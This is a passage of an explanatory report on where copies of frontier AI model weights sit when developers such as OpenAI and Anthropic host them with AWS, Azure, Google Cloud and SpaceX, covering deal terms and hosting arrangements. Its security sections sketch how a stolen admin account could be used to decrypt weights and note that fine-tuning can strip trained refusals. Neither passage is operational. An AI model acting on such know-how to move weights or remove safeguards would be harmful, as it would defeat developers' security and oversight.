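# Cloud partnerships and access to the weights of frontier AI models

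## What are model weights, and why does a cloud host need a copy?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The developers that train these models run them largely in data centres owned by cloud providers, which rent out computing. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a machine must have them in memory to answer a request. A developer that runs its model on another company's machines therefore has to put a copy of the weights there. Who can access that copy depends on how the two companies divide the work.

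### What the weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by large tables of other numbers in successive layers, and produces a score for every possible next token, or fragment of text. The numbers in these tables are the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Engineers choose the model's architecture, which is the set of operations and their order, before training begins.

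Training sets the weights, which start as random values. The software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the token that follows, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training change the same weights to make the model follow instructions and refuse some requests.

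Training accounts for nearly all the expense of producing a model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU is the kind of chip on which most AI runs), and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, by contrast, cost under half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's figures, which are now dated because they describe models from 2023. Someone with a copy of the weights can use the model's abilities without having to assemble the data, chips and methods to train it again.

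Besides weights, a developer's secrets include algorithmic insights, the know-how behind training. A later RAND report discusses these insights, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads and can leak through any of them. Weights are easier to contain because a developer can keep them on a small number of secured servers. Hosting with a cloud provider reduces that advantage by adding servers that somebody else owns.

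### What a copy lets its holder do

Most customers never receive the weights. They use an API, a service that takes a request over the internet and returns only the text of the model's answer. The API's operator can log and filter requests, close an abusive account or withdraw the model. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models beyond itself and Microsoft, its technology partner, and that other parties used its most capable models through an API.

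Someone with a copy of a model's weights can use the model without going through its operator. According to RAND, besides the weights they need only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights.

Most safeguards either are not copied with the weights or can be removed from the copy. Some are separate programs that run alongside the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes classifiers, which are language models that check inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only on biological weapons. A copy of Claude on somebody else's machines would work without these classifiers, and Anthropic's monitoring would not cover its traffic.

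Other safeguards are habits of refusal trained into the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can change these habits by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observes that fine-tuning a model typically takes far less skill, money and computing than training one, and that hostile users can use it to remove safeguards. Anthropic expects this to be easy enough that a model might be unable to pass its misuse tests if the weights were public. It says the same about letting untrusted users fine-tune a model through a service without moderation, so offering fine-tuning through an API can weaken the safeguards even though the weights never move.

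Much of what researchers know about access to weights comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes these models as open to misuse that nobody can monitor and as resistant to control by any single developer. A cloud host is in a very different legal position because it is one identifiable company with a contract and a reputation, but a host with a readable copy could technically do everything that a downloader can. A leak from a host would also be permanent. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its day, and cites cases involving Meta and Mistral.

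### How large a copy is

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one occupies. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

A portable drive can hold one terabyte of model weights. Transferring them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes a little over 13 minutes.

The example is close to a real model. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and ships in a one-byte format, according to vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models. File size doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The chipmaker AMD (2026) reports that Moonshot's later Kimi K3 packs 2.78 trillion parameters into 1.56 terabytes, just over half a byte each, because most of its weights use a four-bit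 format. Moonshot publishes its weights, so anyone can measure them. For the largest models generally, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a range from hundreds of billions of parameters to a few trillion, which implies files of roughly hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes.

A terabyte of weights is easy to store, but running the model is harder. Answering requests with a trained model, called inference, requires the weights to be in the fast memory attached to the chips. The AMD chip in the Kimi K3 test has 288 gibibytes (about 309 gigabytes) of this memory, so a one-terabyte model would need at least four such chips, before counting any working space. AMD used eight for Kimi K3 and placed about 205 gigabytes of weights on each. For Kimi K2 on an older type of chip, vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* gives 16 chips as the minimum for long inputs.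 One of its set-ups splits the tables in each layer eight ways within a machine and divides the layers between two machines.

An operator can't load only the part of the model in use. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks, called experts, and each token uses 16 of them. The next token may use a different 16, so the complete set has to stay in memory across the group of chips, according to AMD. Operators with heavy traffic spread a model across even more chips, because larger groups use the chips more efficiently. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a deployment on 128 GPUs. If demand outgrows one group, the operator starts another, which holds another full copy of the weights.

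The size of the weights also helps defenders. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, hoping that a theft would take long enough for someone to notice. At 10 megabits per second, copying the terabyte would take more than nine days instead of 13 minutes. In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary and said it expected them to eventually become tight enough to make undetected theft very difficult.

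### The path of one copy

A developer can offer its model through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from many developers for AWS's customers. AWS has published some of the steps in this process. The rest follow the general pattern set out by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, though details differ between providers.

1. **The developer's storage.** The developer encrypts the finished weights with a key. It then encrypts that key with a second one, which stays inside a key management service, a system that never gives out its keys but will decrypt things for accounts on an approved list.
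2. **The journey to a cloud region.** A region is a cluster of data centres in one part of the world. The files travel over an encrypted connection. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" per developer in each region where Bedrock operates, and after delivery it makes a "deep copy" of the developer's "inference and training software" there.
3. **Disk.** The weights wait in the cloud's storage. *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture*, a post on AWS's community site and so a second-hand account, places the base model in S3, Amazon's bulk storage service, in an account separate from the one that runs inference.
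4. **The host machine's memory.** When a machine starts serving the model, it fetches the files, obtains decryption through the key service and unlocks the weights. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford laboratory, points out that a program on the machine's ordinary processor handles the weights as well as the GPU.
5. **Accelerator memory.** That program passes each GPU, or other specialised AI chip, its share of the weights. They stay there for as long as the service runs.

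AWS's phrase "inference and training software" does not mention the weights, but Bedrock could not run a model without them. The developer Poolside, whose models run on Bedrock, says in its documentation that its models are encrypted at rest within such an account. According to older AWS wording, which a user quotes in *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, developers uploaded their models to an "escrow account" that Bedrock's inference account could call.

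Ordinary encryption protects the copy while it is stored on disk ("at rest") and while it crosses a network ("in transit"). Someone who steals a drive or taps a cable gets unreadable data, provided the keys were kept elsewhere. Cloud companies routinely advertise both protections, and AWS promises them for Bedrock customers' data.

Neither protects the weights while they are in use. The chips have to multiply the actual numbers, so the machine has to decrypt them first. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the speed and scale of AI inference. Cohere's *Security Model* says that without special hardware, the company that supplies the infrastructure "can read anything in host memory". Hardware of this kind, known as confidential computing, keeps memory encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Cohere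 sells a service built on it and so has a reason to stress the danger, but the technical point is uncontroversial. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* adds that protecting the ordinary processor is not enough, since the weights also pass through GPU memory.

### Physical, administrative and contractual access

"Access to the weights" can mean several things, and arguments about cloud hosting go wrong when people slide from one to another.

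Physical access is the ability to touch the machines, as a technician does when replacing failed drives in a data centre. If the drives are encrypted, the technician can't read the data without the key, and a single GPU from a group of 16 would hold only part of the model. Attacks on the memory of a running machine are more serious, which is why RAND's strictest security levels require hardware that resists physical tampering.

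Administrative access is the ability to control the machines, accounts or keys remotely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an example in which an intruder takes over a developer's administrator account at AWS. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key that encrypts them, edits that key's policy to give themselves access, and decrypts the file. This requires neither physical access to a data centre nor breaking the encryption. Administrative access also comes in degrees. A provider may bar its staff from logging in to a customer's machine, while a management interface still lets them shut the machine down, duplicate it or change its security settings.

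Contractual access is a legal right to use, study or receive the model. For example, OpenAI identified Microsoft in a 2023 statement as the only outside company that had received weights by agreement. Such a right does not by itself give the holder access to the machines that store the model. A company could hold a licence to a model whose only running copy was in a rival's data centre, and it would have to ask for the weights to be delivered.

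Physical access to the machines, administrative control of the software and legal rights to the model can belong to different parties. A landlord who leases space for servers can reach the machines but has no passwords and no right to the model. A developer that rents bare machines administers its own software on hardware it may never see. On Bedrock, an AWS team owns and operates the deployment accounts, and developers have no access to them, so a developer can own a model but be unable to log in to the account running a copy of it.

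### Why developers rent, and why some hosts are also rivals

Developers let cloud providers hold copies of their weights because they need more computing power than most of them could build for themselves. Training a model takes many thousands of chips at once. Serving it takes a group of chips for each running copy, with copies in enough places to answer users quickly at any hour. Cloud providers already have the buildings, power and chips, and they have corporate customers who would rather add a model to an existing account than sign up with a new supplier. Developers increasingly use several providers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, dates Anthropic's partnerships with all three major clouds to November 2025.

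Some of these hosts build their own models. Google trains Gemini and also supplies chips on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude. RAND's two requirements for exploiting a copy, computing power and the architecture, are real obstacles for a criminal group. A large cloud provider already has the computing power, and if it runs inference itself, it needs the architecture or software that contains it. If it also trains competing models, it employs people who could learn from what they saw, and it stands to gain commercially from doing so. This concern is an inference from ability and motive, and a provider also has an obvious motive not to misuse the weights, because being caught reading one customer's weights would give every other customer a reason to leave.

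## Which developers run their models on which clouds, and why?

For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had agreements with the three largest providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, all of which develop competing models. Anthropic also rents machines from SpaceX, which owns the rival model Grok.

Developers make two kinds of agreements with cloud companies. In a computing deal, the developer rents machines to train and run its models. In a distribution deal, the cloud company sells the developer's model to its own customers and keeps a fee. A developer can have one without the other. In mid-2025 OpenAI arranged to run ChatGPT partly on Google's machines, which meant putting weights there, more than a year before Google's customers could buy OpenAI's models. A cloud company may also list a model in its catalogue but handle only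 login and billing while the developer runs the model somewhere else, so a listing is poor evidence of where the weights are.

### OpenAI: from Azure alone to three clouds

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft has invested $13 billion since then. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing, and Azure was the only public cloud that sold OpenAI's best models. Microsoft lost the first position more than a year before the second.

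The computing restriction loosened in January 2025, but Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it new cloud work first. By July OpenAI was also using Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries* reported that Google would supply machines in countries including the US, Japan and the UK.

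In October 2025 OpenAI restructured itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft was left with a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure.

OpenAI also signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in 2025. In February 2026, the two companies announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and that OpenAI would add $100 billion over eight years to the AWS contract. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. The industry measures large data centres by the electrical power they draw. AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing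 teams of AI agents.

That last term was hard to square with Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's products. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the deal but never went to court. The two companies settled the matter by changing their contract on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) listed the new terms:

- OpenAI can serve all its products to customers on any cloud.
- Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and new products ship first on Azure.
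- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer an exclusive one.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue.
- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap.

OpenAI says Azure's head start doesn't apply if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. The Next Web reported the exception as "cannot or chooses not to", which would be easier to satisfy. OpenAI didn't say how long the head start lasts.

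It can't be very long in practice. On 1 June, five weeks after the amendment, AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) announced that customers could use OpenAI's then most capable model in production through Amazon Bedrock. Google followed in October with a private preview for selected business customers, covering GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026).

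AWS may still have some exclusivity over Frontier. OpenAI's April statement lifted Microsoft's restriction but did not mention AWS's position on Frontier, and the October launch on Google Cloud covered models and the Codex coding tool.

### Anthropic: Amazon, Google, then Microsoft

Anthropic never used one cloud exclusively for as long as OpenAI did. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and had invested a total of $8 billion by early 2026. Google also invested, and by 2025 both companies were selling access to Claude to their cloud customers.

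Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia joined Anthropic's partners on 18 November 2025. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. The deal made Claude the only frontier model on sale at all three large clouds. Microsoft has since made Claude generally available on Azure, and Anthropic operates the inference.

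Anthropic then made two larger computing deals in April 2026, one with Google and the chip company Broadcom for about five gigawatts of Google's TPU chips, and the other with Amazon. According to the press release *Amazon and Anthropic expand strategic collaboration*, published by Zawya, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to five gigawatts of capacity. Amazon invested another $5 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain commercial milestones.

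Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay the difference, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published on 26 October 2026. Mint's *Explained* reports that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. The contracts with Google and Microsoft also have minimums. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported that a draft Reuters saw in September put Google's at $111.1 billion and Microsoft's at $31.4 billion. By early November, these had risen to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion in an amended filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

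Anthropic calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider, but its minimum annual spending commitment is now larger with Google. The Google minimum averages about $17 billion a year over slightly more than seven years, compared with $11 billion a year for Amazon.

The investments give the cloud companies little formal control over Anthropic. Amazon has non-voting shares and no board seat or board observer. The filing caps Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* notes that each company can waive its own cap.

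### SpaceX as landlord

SpaceX merged with xAI, the developer of Grok, in early 2026. Although SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil" earlier in the year, the company agreed in May to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

The agreement soon grew beyond one building. According to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic's rented capacity was spread across Colossus and a second site, Colossus II, where SpaceX was also training Grok 5. Anthropic was therefore renting machines at a site where the owner was training a directly competing model. Anthropic said the extra capacity would let it raise usage limits for Claude subscribers, which implies that it runs Claude on SpaceX's machines and so has weights there. Neither company has described how it separates the two operations.

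The original price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. By October, Anthropic and SpaceX had amended the terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the rate would reach about $3.1 billion a month, for a total of up to $120.5 billion. The 90-day exit remained, but neither side could give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

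SpaceX had practical reasons to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX was also about to go public. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* argues that a large paying customer was worth more to SpaceX at that point than a feud, and that revenue from Grok alone probably couldn't pay for the data centre.

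Other developers have since agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX. Reflection AI agreed in June 2026 to pay $150 million a month through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that Google, itself a cloud provider, agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026. These figures don't show which models will run on the machines.

The table shows these arrangements as of early November 2026. Computing and sales have separate columns because their dates often differ.

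| Developer | Host | Computing deal | Model on sale to the host's customers | Competing models the host sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure | 2019 | By 2023 | Claude, Microsoft's own |
| OpenAI | Google Cloud | July 2025 | October 2026, private preview | Gemini, Claude |
| OpenAI | AWS | 2025 | June 2026 | Claude, Amazon's own |
| Anthropic | AWS | 2023 | 2023 | OpenAI's, Amazon's own |
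| Anthropic | Google Cloud | By 2025 | By 2025 | Gemini, OpenAI's (preview) |
| Anthropic | Microsoft Azure | November 2025 | November 2025 | OpenAI's, Microsoft's own |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | May 2026 | No | Grok |
| Reflection AI | SpaceX | June 2026 | No | Grok |
| Google | SpaceX | From October 2026 | No | Grok |

Every host in the table sells a competing model, but developers also use more specialised suppliers. OpenAI uses CoreWeave. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

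### Why developers want several hosts

The plainest reason is that no single supplier has had enough chips. Anthropic planned for its business to grow about tenfold in 2026, but in the spring it was on course to grow eightyfold, and customers ran into usage limits and outages. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as saying it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A company selling shares has some interest in describing its problem as too much demand, but the suppliers' behaviour fits the claim. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, it could easily rent the machines to somebody else because capacity was so short.

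Less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats its computing as one shared pool, so the machines it rents may well hold unreleased models, but it hasn't said which models run on which host.

Using several suppliers also gives a developer some bargaining power. Anthropic has written software that distributes work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD. But it tells investors that moving its workloads to another provider would be "costly" and "time-consuming". The minimum payments make leaving even more expensive.

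A second motive is that many large companies have already promised a cloud provider a certain amount of spending over several years, usually in return for a discount. Suppose a company has promised AWS $10 million this year but expects to use only $8 million. It will owe the other $2 million anyway, so spending it on GPT-5.5 through Bedrock costs nothing extra, whereas buying the same service directly from OpenAI would add $2 million to its budget. AWS charges OpenAI's own prices and counts the usage toward such commitments. Microsoft does the same for Claude, and Google for OpenAI's models.

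Contracts can also tie a customer to the cloud it already uses. InfoQ's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Codex Reach General Availability on Amazon Bedrock* quotes an engineering manager whose company's contracts with its own customers name the firms allowed to process their data. The manager saw using a provider already on the list as the way to avoid getting "fired and sued". Another commenter thought Anthropic had gained a huge advantage from having Claude on Bedrock while OpenAI was absent. Both comments are anonymous forum posts, but Anthropic's accounts support the general idea. Sales through the clouds rose from 11% of its revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026. Some of those customers would presumably have bought from Anthropic directly, so the figure overstates what the clouds added.

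Anthropic made about $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon and Google in 2025 and paid them roughly $351 million, or 16 cents in the dollar, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The rate may have risen since. Fees to Anthropic's sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when sales through the clouds were about $7.8 billion. If the clouds received all of that increase, their rate was around 35 cents in the dollar, but it was probably lower because the fees also cover other partners.

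### What the cloud companies get

A cloud company that invests in a developer can expect to get some of the money back as payment for cloud services. The table compares how much each company has invested with how much the developer has committed to spend with it.

| Investor and cloud | Developer | Investment | Developer's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13 billion | $250 billion |
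| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | $138 billion |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $13 billion or more | At least $110 billion |
| Google | Anthropic | About $23 billion | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion |

(Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus disagree about Amazon's investment. Mint gives $13 billion, which matches the sums in the April press release, and Hindustan Times gives about $18 billion, perhaps because it counts a later instalment.)

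Critics call these deals circular, since the cloud company invests money in the developer and gets it back as payment for computing. Mint reports that Amazon has tied up to $15 billion of its investment in Anthropic to computing capacity, and will release the money in stages as Anthropic reaches agreed levels. But developers have committed to spend several times more on cloud computing than the cloud companies are investing in them, so most of that spending will have to be funded by customers or other investors.

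So far, the money appears to have been more circular for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which a journalist made public, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. On those figures, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than its total revenue, and investors must have covered the gap. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It seems to have paid its cloud bills mostly from sales, at least up to that point, but the largest payments are still to come.

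The cloud companies also want to offer a full range of models, because a customer that can't get Claude on one cloud may open an account with another and take its databases and storage there too. The Next Web credits Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's models with bringing business customers to Azure in 2023 and 2024, and Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the day it gave up those exclusive rights. In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. One analyst quoted by Foley saw the change as a way for Microsoft to depend less on OpenAI while working more closely with Anthropic.

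Google has gone furthest in selling its rivals' models. In an announcement carried in Portuguese by JC's *Google Cloud expande a escolha e flexibilidade* (2026), it claims to be the only large cloud offering all three leading families of closed models, Claude, GPT and its own Gemini. Google's cloud business collects a fee even when a customer chooses a competitor's model over Gemini, and Google also owns part of Anthropic, which makes Claude. KSL's *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* describes selling rivals' models as a strategy to present the cloud unit as a neutral platform. Anthropic, however, warns investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models.

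Anthropic has begun to reduce its dependence on these companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic itself leases the computing equipment, while partners provide the land and power and run the data centres day to day. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a *Fortune* report, puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion over five years and says Anthropic began signing the contracts around the end of September 2026. The plan would move some of Anthropic's work away from companies that sell competing models, but outside firms would still run the buildings where the weights are kept.

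## Who holds and runs the weights under each kind of hosting?

An AWS customer can buy Claude in two ways, which differ in who can access the weights. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model from accounts that Anthropic can't enter. On a newer service, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model and AWS checks the customer's login. AWS bills the customer in both cases.

Hosting arrangements differ mainly in who runs inference:

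- In provider-operated hosting, the cloud provider runs inference itself, from accounts the developer cannot enter.
- In developer-operated hosting, the developer runs inference on machines that the cloud provider owns.
- In resale without hosting, the cloud provider handles login and billing while requests go to a service that the developer runs elsewhere.

Cloud companies don't use these terms. Their documentation explains at length how they handle customers' data but hardly mentions weights, so outsiders mostly have to work out where the weights are stored based on where inference happens.

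### Amazon Bedrock

After a developer delivers a model for Bedrock, AWS runs it in regional Model Deployment Accounts. Each account is a separate area of the cloud with its own users, permissions and storage. AWS says developers can't enter these accounts, so they can't see Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers.

Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it therefore can't log in to inspect, repair or delete AWS's copy. It has to send AWS a new version or ask AWS to remove the old one. AWS's description leaves out how the weights get from the developer to AWS, whether the developer keeps a key that could disable them, and how many copies AWS runs in a region.

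OpenAI's models run on the same AWS system as Anthropic's Claude. AWS's *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.5* says they are served from what AWS calls Bedrock's next-generation inference engine. Customers reach this engine at an address beginning with "bedrock-mantle", and Anthropic lists the same address for Claude. AWS states the deployment-account rule for model providers in general, so it presumably covers OpenAI.

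AWS's public lists of regions show roughly where copies of the weights are. At launch, GPT-5.5 was available only in AWS's Ohio region, and GPT-5.4 in Ohio and Oregon. AWS promised that all processing would stay in the region the customer selected, which is possible only if that region has the weights. OpenAI's deployment accounts in other regions may have held neither model then.

### Provider-run services at Google and Microsoft

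Google sells two versions of Claude. In the one labelled "Google managed", Google operates the service and sets the usage limits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google also decides when to retire each model, and its dates can differ from Anthropic's, so a Claude model could stay in service at Google after Anthropic withdraws it from its own API.

Anthropic's guide mentions no equivalent of Bedrock's deployment accounts and doesn't say whether Anthropic's staff can enter the environment where Google keeps the weights. The weights' locations are also harder to determine than on Bedrock. Google's recommended setting sends each request to any region with spare capacity. Customers can choose a single region only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. For newer models, the narrowest choice is the entire United States or European Union.

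Less is public about the OpenAI models that Google began offering in October 2026. They run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, and isolated gateways handle every query, according to Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026). El Destape's *Google Cloud suma los modelos de OpenAI a su plataforma* gives the same account, and Help Net Security adds that Google Cloud processes the requests. "Dedicated" suggests machines set aside for these models, but either company could administer them. Google's misuse rules let its employees read flagged prompts to these models, so Google probably runs the service.

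Microsoft has long run OpenAI's models for Azure customers. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* describes these models as first-party products, with Microsoft running inference and customers' data staying within Azure. This fits OpenAI's 2023 statement that it had distributed weights to Microsoft. Microsoft says that it also hosts and manages the models from other developers that it sells as "serverless" services, which customers use without managing any machines.

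OpenAI has also rented Azure machines to run ChatGPT. Azure's data centres can therefore hold copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs for its customers and others that OpenAI runs for itself.

### Claude on Azure, from resale to hosting

Claude's arrangement on Azure is different, and it changed during 2026. Microsoft sells Claude through Microsoft Foundry, its service for building applications with AI models. During the preview that began in November 2025, Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. An early version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* described the service as "a commercial integration for billing and access through Azure".

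In April 2026, a Microsoft moderator confirmed on the company's support forum that choosing a European Azure region didn't keep Claude's inference inside Azure's data centres. The moderator was answering *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026). Customers who chose a region in Sweden or Germany could easily miss this and reasonably assume that the model ran there. *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a question posted the same month, cites Microsoft documentation under which Microsoft managed identity, billing and the API surface while Anthropic ran the models.

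At the end of June, Microsoft and Anthropic added a version that runs on Azure, which put copies of Claude on Microsoft's machines. Azure's infrastructure receives the request, runs the API services and performs inference on GPUs, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). Anthropic still operates the inference, according to both Microsoft and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Anthropic is also the data processor, the legal term for a company that handles data on a customer's behalf.

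The older version is still sold as "hosted on Anthropic". Each model appears only once in Microsoft's catalogue, and the customer chooses between the two versions in a settings menu. Azure is the default for any model that offers both.

The current edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists 18 models, seven of which can run on Azure. None of the seven belongs to the Fable or Mythos lines, which include Anthropic's most capable models. A gradual rollout is a simpler explanation than Anthropic keeping its most valuable weights off Microsoft's machines. The Azure version started with two models, and Anthropic says it aims eventually to offer the same models and features in both versions. Withholding the weights would also fit poorly with Anthropic's other partnerships, since Amazon and Google have both offered Fable models through services they run themselves, where Anthropic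 has less control than it has on Azure.

Neither company's announcement says whether Anthropic rents whole machines or virtual ones, or who controls the encryption keys. These details determine how much Microsoft's administrators could do. Microsoft controls the data centres, so it has physical access to the machines in any case.

### When the cloud company only resells

Claude Platform on AWS, launched in May 2026, gives AWS customers a service that Anthropic operates. A request passes through these steps, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*:

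1. The customer's program sends the request to an AWS address, with AWS credentials attached.
2. An AWS gateway creates a signed identity token and forwards it to Anthropic, so that Anthropic knows which customer is asking.
3. Anthropic runs the model and returns the answer.
4. AWS adds the usage to the customer's bill.

AWS processes billing and identity data under this arrangement, and Anthropic processes the prompts and answers. The prompts presumably pass through the AWS gateway, since customers send them to an AWS address. None of these steps requires AWS to run Claude or hold its weights.

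Anthropic gains direct control over the software. It releases new models on this service at the same time as on its own API, and new features typically arrive the same day. On Bedrock, features arrive on AWS's schedule. Some features missing from Bedrock, such as running code that Claude writes, depend on other programs that Anthropic runs alongside the model.

Google's "Anthropic managed" version of Claude follows the same pattern. Google Cloud describes it as a way to use Anthropic's own platform with a Google login and billing through Google's marketplace. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* says the service uses the same Claude API that the customer's team already builds on.

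Developers still have reasons to let the cloud provider run the model. Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need certain US government security approvals, or if AWS must be the only company that processes their data. To win these customers' business, Anthropic gives up direct control over a copy of its weights.

### What "outside the AWS boundary" means

Anthropic says in *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* that it operates the service and that data is processed "outside the AWS boundary". The phrase refers to which company is responsible for the systems that handle the data, not to where they are. A machine that Anthropic rents from AWS and operates itself can be outside this boundary even if it is in an AWS data centre.

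Anthropic warns that requests to Claude Platform on AWS may go to its "primary cloud", and it has named AWS as its primary cloud provider. A customer's prompt could therefore leave the AWS boundary and still end up on an AWS machine, and this may happen often.

The term "Anthropic-managed infrastructure" doesn't identify who owns the machines either. Anthropic publishes a list of its sub-processors, the outside companies that process customer data for it. ConductAtlas, which tracks such lists, reports that AWS, Google Cloud and Azure process data for users of every Anthropic product. A service that Anthropic manages can therefore depend on machines it doesn't own, though the list doesn't show which of these companies' machines hold weights.

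A cloud company that resells a developer's service may also host that developer's weights under another agreement. AWS resells Claude Platform, runs Claude on its own service, Bedrock, and rents machines to Anthropic for training and inference. To find out whether AWS has a copy of a particular Claude model, one would have to check all three arrangements.

### Rented clusters and sealed installations

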